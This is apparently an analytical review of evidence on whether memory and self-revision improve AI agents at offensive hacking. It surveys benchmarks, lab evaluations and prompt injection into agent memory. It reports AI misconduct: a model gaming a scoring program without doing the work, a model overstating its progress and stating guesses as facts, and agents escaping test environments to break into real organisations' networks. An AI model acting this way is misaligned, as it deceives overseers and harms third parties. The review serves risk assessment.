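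A library seems to help when the next target closely resembles the ones it covers, and the same is probably true of a library that an agent builds from its own work. If so, an attacker who breaks into hundreds of similar systems would gain much more from an agent's memory than one who attacks a few unusual targets.

### Comparisons between whole systems

Some of the largest differences that researchers attribute to memory come from comparisons between whole agents rather than from ablations. In *Staying on the Attack Path*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their agent, Intentest, with five others on CTF tasks, running all six on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Intentest solved 75% of the hard tasks and Claude Code solved none. These percentages are consistent with a set of 12 hard tasks, which would mean Intentest solved nine. On easy tasks, Intentest solved 100% and Claude Code 81.8%.

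Intentest stores each fact it has verified in a graph and pursues a new idea only if recorded facts support it. Wang and colleagues believe this graph determines which tasks Intentest can solve. But Intentest also has its own scheduler, several agents working in parallel and a library of guidance drawn from earlier reports. Wang and colleagues could not test their belief by removing the graph, because the rest of the system is built on it.

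As a substitute, they point to VulnBot, an agent that shares plain-text notes instead of a graph and solved 25% of the hard tasks. They acknowledge that VulnBot also differs from Intentest in other ways. Part of the explanation may also be how long the agents kept trying. Claude Code stopped after an average of 20.5 rounds on the hard tasks, about half of the 40 it was allowed. The graph held state within a single task, and Claude Code started each task with a fresh conversation.

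When Wang and colleagues removed the library of guidance from Intentest, it solved as many tasks as before but needed more rounds. The average rose from 7 rounds to 11 for all successful tasks, and from 9.4 to 18.3 for the hard ones. Each extra round against a live network risks detection, so a library that only saves time in a test could decide whether a real attack succeeds. Wang and colleagues suggest adding successful attacks to the library as the agent completes them, which would make it a growing memory, but they have not tested this.

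Peng and colleagues compared 13 open-source agents built for penetration testing with two general coding agents, and had more than 15 researchers examine over 1,500 logs. Several of the agents' memory systems barely worked. One agent wrote notes frequently but read them back only twice in all its logs. It did so once while summarising work it had already finished, and once when the notes misled it into repeating an approach that kept failing. The developers of another agent wrote a function for recording successes but never connected it to the agent. A third agent compressed its history whenever it passed 6,400 tokens, and so lost clues before it could use them.

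Removing any of these memories would probably have changed little, and could even have helped. An ablation measures only how much an agent gains from the memory it has. If the gain is zero, the agent may simply never have consulted its notes, and a better memory could still be useful.

The strongest agents did not always have elaborate memories either. The highest scorer, with 88 points, had no mechanism for compressing its history. It divided each task into small parts, so the history rarely grew long enough to need compressing. The two general coding agents scored 72 and 69 with simple instructions and their built-in handling of long contexts, and each beat nine of the 13 specialised agents.

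Security agents commonly keep poor records of what they have learned. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, describes a review in which five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, examined 111 studies from 2025 and 2026. They found that agents can handle the separate stages of a penetration test but lose track of what they know when one stage leads to the next. Agents mix up which password belongs to which machine, or rely on a network route that no longer exists. The reviewers attribute most failed attempts to move between machines to such outdated information. They also cite a benchmark on which only 31% of attempts succeeded from beginning to end.

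The review's main counterexample is Incalmo, a research system that reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated environments, while the best competing system did so in 3. That gap is too large to be chance, but this is another comparison between whole systems, so it does not show how much of the gap comes from better record-keeping. Also, not every agent still regularly loses track of its progress between stages. GPT-6.2 Astra could not have completed Zero Energy so reliably if it did.

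One study in the review does concern memory across sessions, but treats it as a weakness. According to Markovic, it found that a web page controlled by an attacker can plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory that carry over into later sessions and other websites. Attackers' own agents may be vulnerable to the same attack if they keep memories and read material that defenders have prepared for them.

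### How much of this concerns memory across sessions

Sorting the ablations by what the researchers removed leaves little direct evidence on the hypothesis.

| Experiment | What the researchers removed | Does it outlast the task? | Where its contents came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Database of facts about the target | No | The agent's current task |
| Mai and colleagues | Selection from the task record | No | The agent's current task |
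| Mai and colleagues | Ready-made attack programs | Yes | Other people |
| Wang and colleagues | Guidance from earlier reports | Yes | Other people |
| Peng and colleagues | External knowledge bases | Yes | Mostly other people |
| He and colleagues | Long-term memory | Yes | Expert entries and the agents' earlier tasks |

Only He and colleagues tested whether agents improve by remembering their own work. Their result supports the growth claim for finding and exploiting flaws in software that an agent can study and attack repeatedly. It does not support the boundary claim, because success rose gradually as the memory grew. The result comes from a single experiment with a model that is now well behind the best. None of the agents in the table rewrote its own scaffold, so these experiments did not test the stronger form of the growth claim, in which an agent also revises its tools.

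These experiments also cannot show whether memory helps a novice more than an expert, because the agents worked alone and no team varied the skill of the person giving the instructions.

None of these teams interrupted an agent partway through an attack, cleared its context and restarted it both with and without its saved record. That would test whether a long operation needs memory across sessions, and without it the results on within-task state matter less. Deng and colleagues state that neither their planner nor their memory addresses continuity between sessions. Clearing the context might not hurt the agent. TermiAgent did far better with a small part of its record than with all of it, so an agent that restarted with a short, accurate summary might outperform one that had kept a single session open for days.

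## Experiments in which agents revise their own instructions and tools

Other researchers have tested the stronger form of the growth claim by letting agents rewrite their own instructions, tools and skill libraries after seeing the results of earlier attempts. These experiments can show whether an agent improves when no skilled person corrects it, and some also show whether the improvement carries over to targets it has not seen.

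### Learning from failures on one target

In their $36 experiment, Wei and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model with public weights and 32 billion parameters. They dropped ten unsolvable tasks from InterCode CTF's 100 and divided the rest into 54 practice tasks and 36 test tasks. The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test tasks on average in a single attempt. They then compared five ways of improving the agent, giving each 8 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor (GPU).

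In the most successful of the five, the model revised its opening instructions for a task after each failed attempt. This produced the gain of more than 40%, from about 21 of the 36 tasks to at least 29.

Part of that gain comes from trying more often. The 58% is for one attempt, but the improved figure counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. A fairer comparison is with an agent that makes repeated attempts without revising its instructions. The budget allowed up to 33 of those attempts per task but at most 15 with revised instructions, and the revising agent still did better. It had learned something from its failures without anyone explaining them. But the model is now very old and the tasks come from a contest for high-school students, so the size of the improvement is a poor guide to how much current agents would gain on harder targets.

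*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more ambitious form of self-revision with newer models. Its agent starts with a minimal scaffold. When the agent fails, the model diagnoses what went wrong and revises the agent's instructions, its skill library and the way command results are presented. Revised versions then retry the same target, up to 16 attempts in all. The study used four open models and three benchmarks: 192 CTF tasks, 33 penetration-testing exercises and 40 flaws in real web applications. It ran the web flaws twice, once with a description of the flaw and once without, which makes 16 combinations of model and test.

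Going from 4 attempts to 16 raised the unchanged agent's score by only 1.4 percentage points on average. The self-revising agent finished 13.6 points above the unchanged agent's 16-attempt score and was ahead in all 16 combinations. Its gains ranged from 5 to 39 points, with a median of about 10. The largest gain was on the penetration-testing exercises, where one model solved 21 of the 33 instead of 8.

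Some of this gain may come from variety rather than learning. Sixteen attempts by an agent with fixed instructions tend to resemble one another, and almost any change to the instructions might lead it to try something new. The comparison with an unchanged agent cannot separate the two explanations. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker with a single target, but it matters for the claim that the agent's abilities grow, because variety gives the agent nothing useful to carry over to the next job.

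The web flaws give a rough measure of how much an operator's knowledge helps. With a description of the flaw and 16 attempts, the unchanged agent solved about 30% of the tasks, averaged over the four models. The self-revising agent solved about the same share without the description. An experienced operator is more likely than a novice to know what kind of flaw to look for, so self-revision made up for some of the knowledge a novice may lack. Self-revision raised the share of tasks solved by about 14 percentage points without the description and about 7 with it. This gives some support to the idea that an agent's own learning helps novices more than experts, although no people took part and a written description is only a small part of expertise.

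Both experiments depended on the agent being able to fail repeatedly without consequences. Wei and colleagues found smaller gains when the agent had only one attempt at each test task, as it would against a target that cannot be reset, because it then had to do all its learning beforehand. Letting the agent work longer within its one attempt helped only up to a point. Retraining the model on its own successes used 7.1 of the 8 GPU hours, including a final test. Revising the agent's working procedure used about two hours per version, so the budget covered only about three versions.

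Even these results may overstate how well the agent would do on live networks. The test tasks were the same CTF exercises, scored on a single attempt, and no defender reacted to the agent's actions.

### Whether the improvement carries over

Wei and colleagues retrained the model on records of 33 successful attempts at the practice tasks, and it then did better on test tasks it had never seen. Longer training raised its first-attempt score on the practice tasks but made its attempts more alike, so repeated attempts helped less. A model could also design a better working procedure for an agent running on the same model, although scores varied widely between successive versions. In both cases, the practice and test tasks came from the same contest and were matched for difficulty. An attacker's practice material would rarely resemble the real target so closely.

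CyberEvolver provides no direct evidence on transfer between targets, because it starts each new target with the original minimal agent. Fan and colleagues left transfer out because existing benchmarks group tasks too coarsely to show which ones share a type of flaw. They also argue that transfer is harder in security than in ordinary programming. A better code search tool helps with most programming tasks, whereas two targets with the same type of flaw may need different tools and reasoning.

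Their comparison with ACE, a general self-improvement method, does test transfer. With ACE, a model keeps a written playbook of advice and revises it as it works. In one version, the agent carried a single playbook through an entire benchmark, so lessons from earlier targets were available on later ones. Its results ranged from 15.1 points below the unchanged agent's 16-attempt score to 12.1 points above it.

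That comparison is unfair to ACE. Fan and colleagues imply in the caption of their main results table that both agents had 16 attempts per target, but they state elsewhere that ACE had only four. They also report the unchanged agent's score after four attempts, which allows an equal comparison. In another test, they gave ACE 16 attempts and a separate playbook for each target.

| Method | What it learned from | Attempts per target | Average difference from the unchanged agent with equal attempts | Range |
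|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, one shared playbook | Earlier targets | 4 | −1.9 points | −14.8 to +13.5 |
| ACE, one playbook per target | The same target | 16 | +3.8 points | −6.1 to +21.2 |
| CyberEvolver | The same target | 16 | +13.6 points | +5.0 to +39.3 |

On equal terms, the shared playbook made no clear difference on average. Its effect of −1.9 points cannot be distinguished from zero because results varied so much between models and benchmarks. The averages also include the first targets in each benchmark, when the playbook was almost empty, and ACE used a somewhat different scaffold from the unchanged agent. The result is therefore weak evidence that lessons from earlier targets do harm, but it is evidence against a large and dependable benefit.

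A second general method, HGM, revises the agent's own code and keeps the versions that perform best. Fan and colleagues ran it with one model on the 40 web flaws without descriptions. Its best version solved 20% of them, the same share that the unchanged agent solved in 16 attempts. All the versions together solved 25% after 640 runs, an average of 16 per target, while CyberEvolver solved 37.5%. Most of HGM's revisions changed only how the agent called its tools.

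These results seem to conflict with the experiment by He and colleagues, in which agents that stored their own lessons kept improving over a long series of tasks. The most likely explanation is that their tasks were more alike. Every CyberGym task called for the same kind of work, whereas the ACE playbook had to cover much more varied targets and, on two of the three benchmarks, could draw on no more than 40 of them.

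Research outside security supports this explanation. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, studied agents that carry out AI research, such as speeding up a program or training a better model, on tasks scored from 0 to 1. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 revised the scaffold of an agent running on another model, LongCat-2.0, over four rounds. The agent's average score rose by 0.12 on the three tasks used for the revisions and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type. When GPT-5.5 used the revised scaffold on tasks of that type, its score rose by 0.03. Scores on unrelated types of task did not clearly improve.

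The benefit thus shrank as the new tasks became less like the old ones. One model made the revisions and another did the work, so this was closer to coaching than to self-improvement. A novice with access to a capable model could get the same kind of coaching, even if they couldn't judge its quality.

### Skills that people write and skills that models write

If agents could write skill libraries as good as an expert's, a novice would no longer need the expert. The most direct comparison is in *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks from eight fields. Each combination was tested with and without skills that people had written for each general type of task. These skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

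On three of the combinations, the agent also wrote its own skills and then worked with only those.

| Scaffold and model | Human-written skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

Both columns show the change from having no skills. The self-written skills did harm for several reasons. Sometimes the agent never found the skills it had written, and sometimes writing them took effort away from the task. When the agent did use them, they could contain errors stated as fact.

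The size of this harm is uncertain. *SoK* reports results from an earlier version of the benchmark, with different models, in which self-written skills lowered success by only 1.3 points on average, though they showed no benefit in either version.

This is strong evidence that current models are poor substitutes for an expert author, but weaker evidence that agents can't learn from experience. The agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, so they could use only the model's existing knowledge. An agent that writes a skill after working at length on a similar task can include what worked. CyberEvolver's agents revised their skills after failures and did improve, although they also revised much besides their skills.

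Security was among the fields where human-written skills helped most, with a gain of 18.9 points, but it had only seven tasks. The success rate on one defensive task, detecting intrusions, rose from 0% to 81.5%. If that task is one of the seven, it accounts for nearly 12 of the 18.9 points. The gain is therefore weak evidence against Chacko and Islam's finding that stored guidance made no clear difference on CTF tasks.

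The benchmark also suggests that a library can become too large. Skills raised scores by 19 points on tasks that came with two or three of them, and by 10 points on tasks that came with four or more. Skills written as comprehensive documentation added less than one point. The agents in these tests were given skills suited to the task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports tests on 84 SkillsBench tasks in which performance fell substantially when agents had to choose which skills to load, and again when irrelevant skills were mixed in with the useful ones.

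An agent that adds a skill after every job will face the same selection problem. In the survey of dynamic skill libraries, Li finds that simple search can work less well as a library grows and that agents may use skills often without benefiting from them. An expert could prune the library, but a novice would have to trust the agent to do it.

### When stored experience hurts

Bad notes can also make an agent perform worse than one that starts afresh. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues interrupted agents about halfway through a task, then let them continue either with everything they had learned or with only the unfinished solution, without their conversation history, notes and comments. This is close to the restart test that the security ablations lacked.

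The agents usually did better with the record of their experience. For six of the seven models, the next version of the solution scored 0.04 to 0.15 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for the seventh it scored slightly lower. Weaker models tended to gain more. In a smaller number of cases, the record preserved a premature conclusion or kept the agent on an approach that could lead only to a mediocre result, while an agent without the record was free to try another.

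Lessons from other tasks were less reliable. Each model wrote down what it had learned from one task and then attempted others in the same category. The average change in score ranged from a gain of 0.093 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a loss of 0.017 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's lessons stressed checking results and undoing bad changes, which would help with almost any task, and its runs no longer ended with a score of zero. Claude Opus 4.7 spent six rounds applying a time-saving method that had worked on the first task but slowed down the second.

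Gemini carried over something worse, a way it had learned to satisfy the scoring program without doing the work. It used this again to get a high score for a program that was no faster. Wei and colleagues' argument for self-improvement in security depends on a reliable signal of success. If an agent can fake that signal, storing its experience may make it steadily better at doing so. A captured flag is hard to fake, but an operator who relies on the agent's own report of its progress has no such protection.

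Task selection may also have made the lessons look more useful than they were. Li, Yang and colleagues chose tasks whose original scores left room for improvement, then compared new runs with those same scores. Some of these scores were probably low by chance, so the new runs would have tended to score higher even without any lessons.

Notes that were once correct can also mislead an agent. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a puzzle game in which the effect of a control reverses between levels. In all three of its runs, Claude Opus 5 assumed the old direction still applied in a level where it was wrong. In one run it corrected the mistake, then applied the correction to the next level, where that was wrong too. The agent could not have found the original error by checking its record of the first level, because the belief was true there. Two companies'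 networks may differ in the same way, and on a live network a single wrong assumption could alert the defenders.

Rewriting the notes also adds errors. In one comparison in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent that kept raw records of its earlier work reached 76.6% accuracy, while one that repeatedly condensed its experience into lessons reached 43.2%. The model grouped unrelated cases together and drew lessons that were too general, and later updates built on these mistakes. In the clearest case, the agent got worse at the problems it had learned from.

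Correct notes do not always help either. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents had the right fact available in 55 difficult test episodes but acted on it in only 30. Better organisation can solve part of the problem. *LifeMem* (2026) reports that unsorted memory became cluttered as tasks accumulated and interfered with earlier skills, whereas grouping the records by type of procedure made the average effect positive. None of these four studies concerned attacks, but the failures they describe in how models write and use notes would probably affect security agents too.

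### Whether the improvement continues

An agent that learns one useful lesson and then stops learning would pass a test of transfer but would not support the growth claim. The best evidence on longer sequences comes from machine-learning research. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of three to five related tasks, with 30 minutes per task. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from task to task, and the other started each task without them.

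A quarter of the way through the time allowed, the agents with memory led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline the lead had fallen to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Memory made the agents faster but did not consistently improve their final solutions. Much of the early lead came from reaching a working solution sooner, because an agent scored zero until it had one. Two of the agents produced theirs about nine minutes sooner with memory.

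An attacker studying a program on their own machine could wait for the agent without memory to catch up. On a defended network, a head start could matter as much as the rounds that Intentest's library saved, if the lessons suit the new target.

Qin and colleagues also found that the advantage tended to grow from task to task in their artificial series, where the same hidden structure recurred. But those series had only five tasks, too few to show whether the growth would continue or level off. In *AhaBench* (2026), seeing solved examples raised one model's score on new puzzles by 12.6 points, but only some models benefited, and the examples did not replace guidance.

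Security researchers have hardly studied how memory across sessions affects agents. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) cites 32 works on agents that learn from feedback within a session, but only three on storing successful runs for later tasks. Li adds that studies of skill libraries that change over time often report only a final score, which does not show whether the library was still improving, had stopped improving or had started to get worse.

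There is good evidence that security agents can make one-off gains on targets that can be reset. In that setting, an agent can correct some of its own mistakes and solve tasks that repeated attempts alone would not. The evidence that these gains transfer to other targets is much weaker, and transfer seems to require that the new target resemble the old ones. The evidence for sustained growth still comes mainly from a single experiment by He and colleagues, and none of the experiments followed an agent that kept revising its own scaffold over a long series of different targets.

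None of the agents needed an expert to explain their failures, but researchers had built the software that let them learn, and the benchmarks reliably showed whether an attempt had succeeded. A novice with the same software and reliable feedback could improve an agent on a practice target without understanding what had changed. To attack a live network, the novice would have to rely on that improvement carrying over at the first attempt.

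## What capability tests by laboratories and institutes assume about memory

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test how much it could help an attacker, and some let government institutes test it as well. A company usually publishes its results in a system card, a long report released with the model. The results inform decisions about who may use the model and with what safeguards. As far as companies and institutes describe their methods, the agent begins each attempt with no record of earlier ones and works without a person's help. A high score therefore counts against the ceiling claim, which predicts that an agent working under these conditions adds little to what its operator can do. A low score is harder to interpret, because memory might have raised it.

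### What earlier evaluations varied

Wei and colleagues compared seven evaluations published from 2023 to 2025: four academic papers, two system cards, and a joint report by the UK and US governments' institutes. They noted whether each varied the number of attempts at a task or the number of rounds in an attempt, where a round is one action by the agent and the response to it. They also noted whether the agent could improve itself by revising its instructions, retraining its model or redesigning its working procedure.

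| Evaluation | Attempts per task | Rounds per attempt | Could the agent improve itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode | Not varied | 1 to 10 | No |
| NYU CTF | 5 | Not varied | No |
| Cybench | 3 | Not varied | No |
| EnIGMA | Not varied | Not varied | No |
| OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini | 12 | Not varied | No |
| Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | Not varied | No |
| UK and US institutes' report on o1 | 10 | 1 to 100 | No |

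The tests allowed such different numbers of attempts that their scores are hard to compare. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt would have a 14% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts, the number used in Cybench, and a 79% chance in 30, the number used in Anthropic's card.

### Longer attempts in the 2026 tests

Since then, evaluators have given agents much longer attempts but have kept each attempt separate. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's method. In its cyber tests, each model made five independent attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt on 71 CTF tasks and up to 100 million on The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network. The scaffold reported whether the agent had completed the task but gave no signals of partial progress.

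AISI used nearly the same method for tests in software, mathematics and medicine, where the scaffold compacted the conversation whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. An agent can therefore fail, learn that it has failed, and try something else while keeping at least a summary of what went wrong. This within-task state can include a good deal of experience in an attempt of 100 million tokens, but the agent loses all of it before the next attempt.

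McFadyen and colleagues also examined whether a fixed number of tokens is better used on one long attempt or on several shorter ones that share no information. Splitting the tokens helped most on plain questions in medicine and general knowledge, and least on programming and mathematics tasks in which the agent works in a computing environment that keeps its changes. They left the cyber tests out of this comparison, but a simulated attack also takes place in such an environment. The finding suggests that an agent attacking a network would do worse if it had to start afresh, though it does not show how much worse.

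AISI's measure of time horizons uses a much tighter limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI chose this limit to keep results comparable over time and says that it understates what models can do. The six longest tasks would each take a human expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time within the limit, and completed the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Its failures on the sixth task were therefore due to a shortage of tokens. It did not need lessons from other tasks or guidance from an expert.

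Scores on the simulated networks rose quickly during 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes ten attempts by Mythos Preview at The Last Ones in April, three of which succeeded. The model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

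The rise from three successes in ten attempts to six could easily be chance, because three in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The later version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version never did, and this is stronger evidence that the later version was better.

### What the evaluators supply

Anthropic's tests concentrate on a narrower skill, turning a flaw in a program into a working attack. Its most recent releases are Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as one model with two levels of safeguards. The results here are for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, whose system card reports four cyber tests, all with the safeguards switched off.

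| Test | Attempts and limits | What the agent received | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | 5 per type of crash | 50 types of known crash in the browser | 245 working attacks in 250 attempts |
| ExploitBench | 10 per flaw, up to 300 turns each | A flawed program and the code that repairs it | 222 complete attacks in 410 attempts |
| OSS-Fuzz | About 830 starting points, no limit given | A place to start, but no clues about flaws | Top score on 17 targets |
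| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws, 2 or 6 hours each | Source code and an input that triggers the flaw | Better than Mythos 5 |

Anthropic does not report a token budget for any of these tests or mention memory between attempts. It describes half of the ExploitBench attempts as single and uninterrupted. The agents probably started from nothing each time, because success rates over many attempts would be hard to interpret if agents had carried notes from one attempt to the next.

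The results vary with how much the agent received at the start. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 started with crashes that someone had already found, and it almost always succeeded. In OSS-Fuzz, it had no such help and reached the top score on only about 2% of targets. The tests also differ in other ways, including how well protected the targets were. In OSS-Fuzz, the agent found at least a crash in 78.7% of attempts, so the difficulty lay mainly in exploiting flaws. Still, a novice could not easily obtain some of what evaluators provide.

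An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, discovered the crashes used in the Firefox test. Anthropic in effect passed one agent's findings to another, as cross-session memory does. Mythos 5.1 added nothing to the stored findings as it worked, though, so its 250 attempts show how well a model can use inherited findings but not whether it would improve by keeping its own.

ExploitBench also includes a small experiment on what an operator adds. In half of the attempts, whenever the model stopped early without a complete attack, the scaffold told it to keep trying. This raised the average score from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16. Telling an agent to continue is about the least an operator can do, and it takes no knowledge of security. An expert who read the agent's work and suggested a different approach might add far more, but Anthropic did not test that.

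The card omits CyberGym, which Anthropic dropped because its models had reached the top of the scale. On that benchmark, He and colleagues found that agents kept improving as they stored their own lessons, at success rates of around 30%. Newer models score so high on it that there is almost no room left to measure such improvement. To find out whether memory still helps, an evaluator would need tasks that the best models usually fail.

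### Memory in the weights

Clearing an agent's context does not remove what the model learned in training, and some test scores may depend on that knowledge. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model scored 100% on ExploitBench, but only 39.0% after OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months. The model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym.

noze concludes that the original test no longer measures anything useful. A further possibility is that the model had read about some of the older flaws. People publish analyses of serious flaws, often with code, and a model trained on those pages starts with knowledge that no evaluator can clear. The newer flaws may also simply have been harder, since three months of recent discoveries need not resemble the original set. Either way, the score of 39% is the better guide to how the model would do against a flaw it has never encountered.

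This complicates the comparison between agents with and without memory, because an agent without cross-session memory may still have learned thousands of old attacks in training. It lacks information about anything after its training, including recent flaws and its own earlier work, so a stored library might help most with recent flaws. That would fit the earlier finding that libraries work best when they contain tested code for the specific flaw being attacked, but nobody has tested whether a library would close the gap on the rebuilt ExploitBench.

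When OpenAI looks for misuse, it treats a series of sessions as a possible single effort. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that the company improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations and now monitors more context for users it considers high-risk. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A capability test that treats every attempt as separate cannot show how much an effort that spans several sessions might achieve.

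### Irregular's private tests

Irregular keeps its tasks private, which makes models less likely to have learned the answers in training. Its Atomic suite tests single skills, such as finding and exploiting one flaw. Irregular reports that, without human guidance, the best models solved almost none of the suite's hard tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. It attributes the rise to a combination of better reasoning, training data and scaffolds. Its figures cannot show how much each contributed, because the scaffolds changed along with the models.

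By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved 20 of the suite's 22 challenges at least once, according to Irregular. That measure suits an attacker who can retry without consequences. For an attacker with a single chance, the average success rate matters more, and it was 59% on the longer attacks in CyScenarioBench.

In late 2025, Irregular named memory as one of the main obstacles to longer attacks. Models lost track of a network's layout and of what they had already done, and Irregular expected better memory and context handling to let them carry out more of an intrusion. It was describing memory within a single task. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan, adapt and recover from failures over a whole attack, and Astra scored more than double what GPT-5.6 Sol did. So models have since overcome at least part of the obstacle, although Irregular's figures do not show whether the improvement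 came from better record-keeping or better planning. The failure may already be rare in some agents. When *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) added a memory layer to an autonomous penetration-testing agent, the lapse it was meant to correct never occurred.

### How far a model gets alone

The strongest result against the ceiling claim is still GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of Zero Energy, a hardened network, in all 12 of its attempts. With that record, the true success rate under the same conditions is unlikely to be below about 78%. AISI, which designed the network with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, had not expected a model to do this so soon, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

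A test published in June 2026 covers many more models and targets. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) describes how researchers ran 19 models, some with public weights and some without, against 300 servers built for the test. Each server ran one vulnerable service alongside one or three secure ones. The agent had common security tools but no knowledge of the target and no hint about which service was vulnerable. It had to survey the server, choose an approach, and adapt when something failed.

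The weakest model broke into 10.7% of the 300 servers and the strongest into 69.3%. With that many servers, the margin of error on the higher figure is about five percentage points. All the models worked in a general-purpose scaffold, so the difference of nearly 59 points must come mostly from the models themselves. No memory experiment described so far produced a difference that large on comparable tasks. The closest was by Mai and colleagues, whose agent lost 34 points when they stopped choosing which parts of its own record it saw.

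The servers were far easier to attack than a company's network. Each had a vulnerable service and no defender, and a successful attack ended with access to a single machine. Tech Times points out, however, that attackers do not need an expert agent if a cheap one works on enough poorly secured systems. A novice who ran the best of these agents against a hundred similar servers could expect to get into about 69. That estimate does not depend on the novice's skill or on what the agent remembers.

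Whether the same is true of harder targets depends on what evaluators contribute that a novice would have to supply. The scaffold is probably the smallest of these contributions. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used a simple one, with the default settings of AISI's evaluation software and no adjustments for particular tasks. They regard their results as a lower bound on what the models can do. A novice could use similar software without knowing much about security.

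Access to the target can matter more than memory. On The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the agent starts inside the network, so somebody must already have broken in. AISI also doesn't penalize the agent for setting off alarms. In a real attack, the operator would have to decide how cautious the agent should be, and might have no second chance if it was careless.

Access to the model is the greatest obstacle for most novices. The test scores come from models without their usual safeguards. Anthropic says that when the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, detected a prohibited cyber request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered it. The safeguards detected every kind of cyber test that Anthropic ran, so Fable 5.1 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 was therefore about one generation ahead of what a novice could use.

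The operator also has to judge the agent's reports. Anthropic's staff found that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how much it had finished, and repeated actions that were not working. They observed this in ordinary research work, not in attacks. Without a clear signal of success, such as a captured flag, an operator would need either the expertise to notice these errors or enough attempts to succeed despite them.

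*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works on cyber defence, argues, by contrast, that these tests understate the danger. It says evaluators should assess the whole system, meaning the model, its scaffold, its tools and how freely it can act, but does not list memory. Booz Allen is right that a better scaffold can raise scores, and the ablations support this for older models. But GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeds every time on Zero Energy, so neither a better scaffold nor memory could raise its score there.

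The ceiling claim is wrong for weakly defended targets when the model has no safeguards. An operator who can choose a target and start the agent can achieve more than their own skill would allow, even if the agent remembers nothing afterwards. The claim could still hold for well-defended networks, where no published test has shown an agent reliably succeeding against people trying to stop it, and for novices limited to public models with working safeguards. In both cases, the tests don't show whether skill, memory or a better model would raise the limit most.

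### A discovery made with one researcher

Some results from 2026 came from less controlled settings than a benchmark. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. The weakness effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without noticing it. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK was not yet in use.

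The model contributed something that a whole community of specialists had missed, so its usefulness went beyond existing human knowledge. But a researcher took part, and may have chosen the problem, rejected false leads or recognised the result as important. The case therefore shows how much a model can add to an expert's work, but is little evidence of what a novice could have done with the same 60 hours. Most novices also could not spend $100,000.

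HAWK is also a poor test of memory, because the result does not depend on the model having learned from earlier discoveries. Sixty hours of work would probably fill a context window many times over, so something must have carried the work forward, whether summaries, files or the researcher's own notes. Any of these would count as within-task state, because the model had only one problem to solve.

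### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In several tests in 2026, agents attacked systems their evaluators had not meant them to touch. One of these attacks, at OpenAI in July, became known as the Hugging Face incident. Booz Allen describes a model that found previously unknown flaws, left its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network.

No operator asked for this attack, so no operator's skill could have guided it. The incident is therefore stronger evidence against the ceiling claim than a score on a simulated network, where the evaluators choose the target and can make it easier than they intend. It also shows that a model can sometimes break into a network in real use. But the evaluators were specialists who had given the model a demanding security task, the tools to attempt it and a great deal of computing power, and a novice would have had to arrange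 all of that.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its model Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations. An outside partner had built the tests, and Claude was supposed to be in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, then a fourth in a set that this search had missed. A much broader search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

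These numbers suggest that real systems are not always harder to break into than simulated ones. They do not give a success rate, because most of the agents were working on simulated targets and had no reason to look elsewhere. One of the four incidents, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a model much weaker than those that completed Zero Energy.

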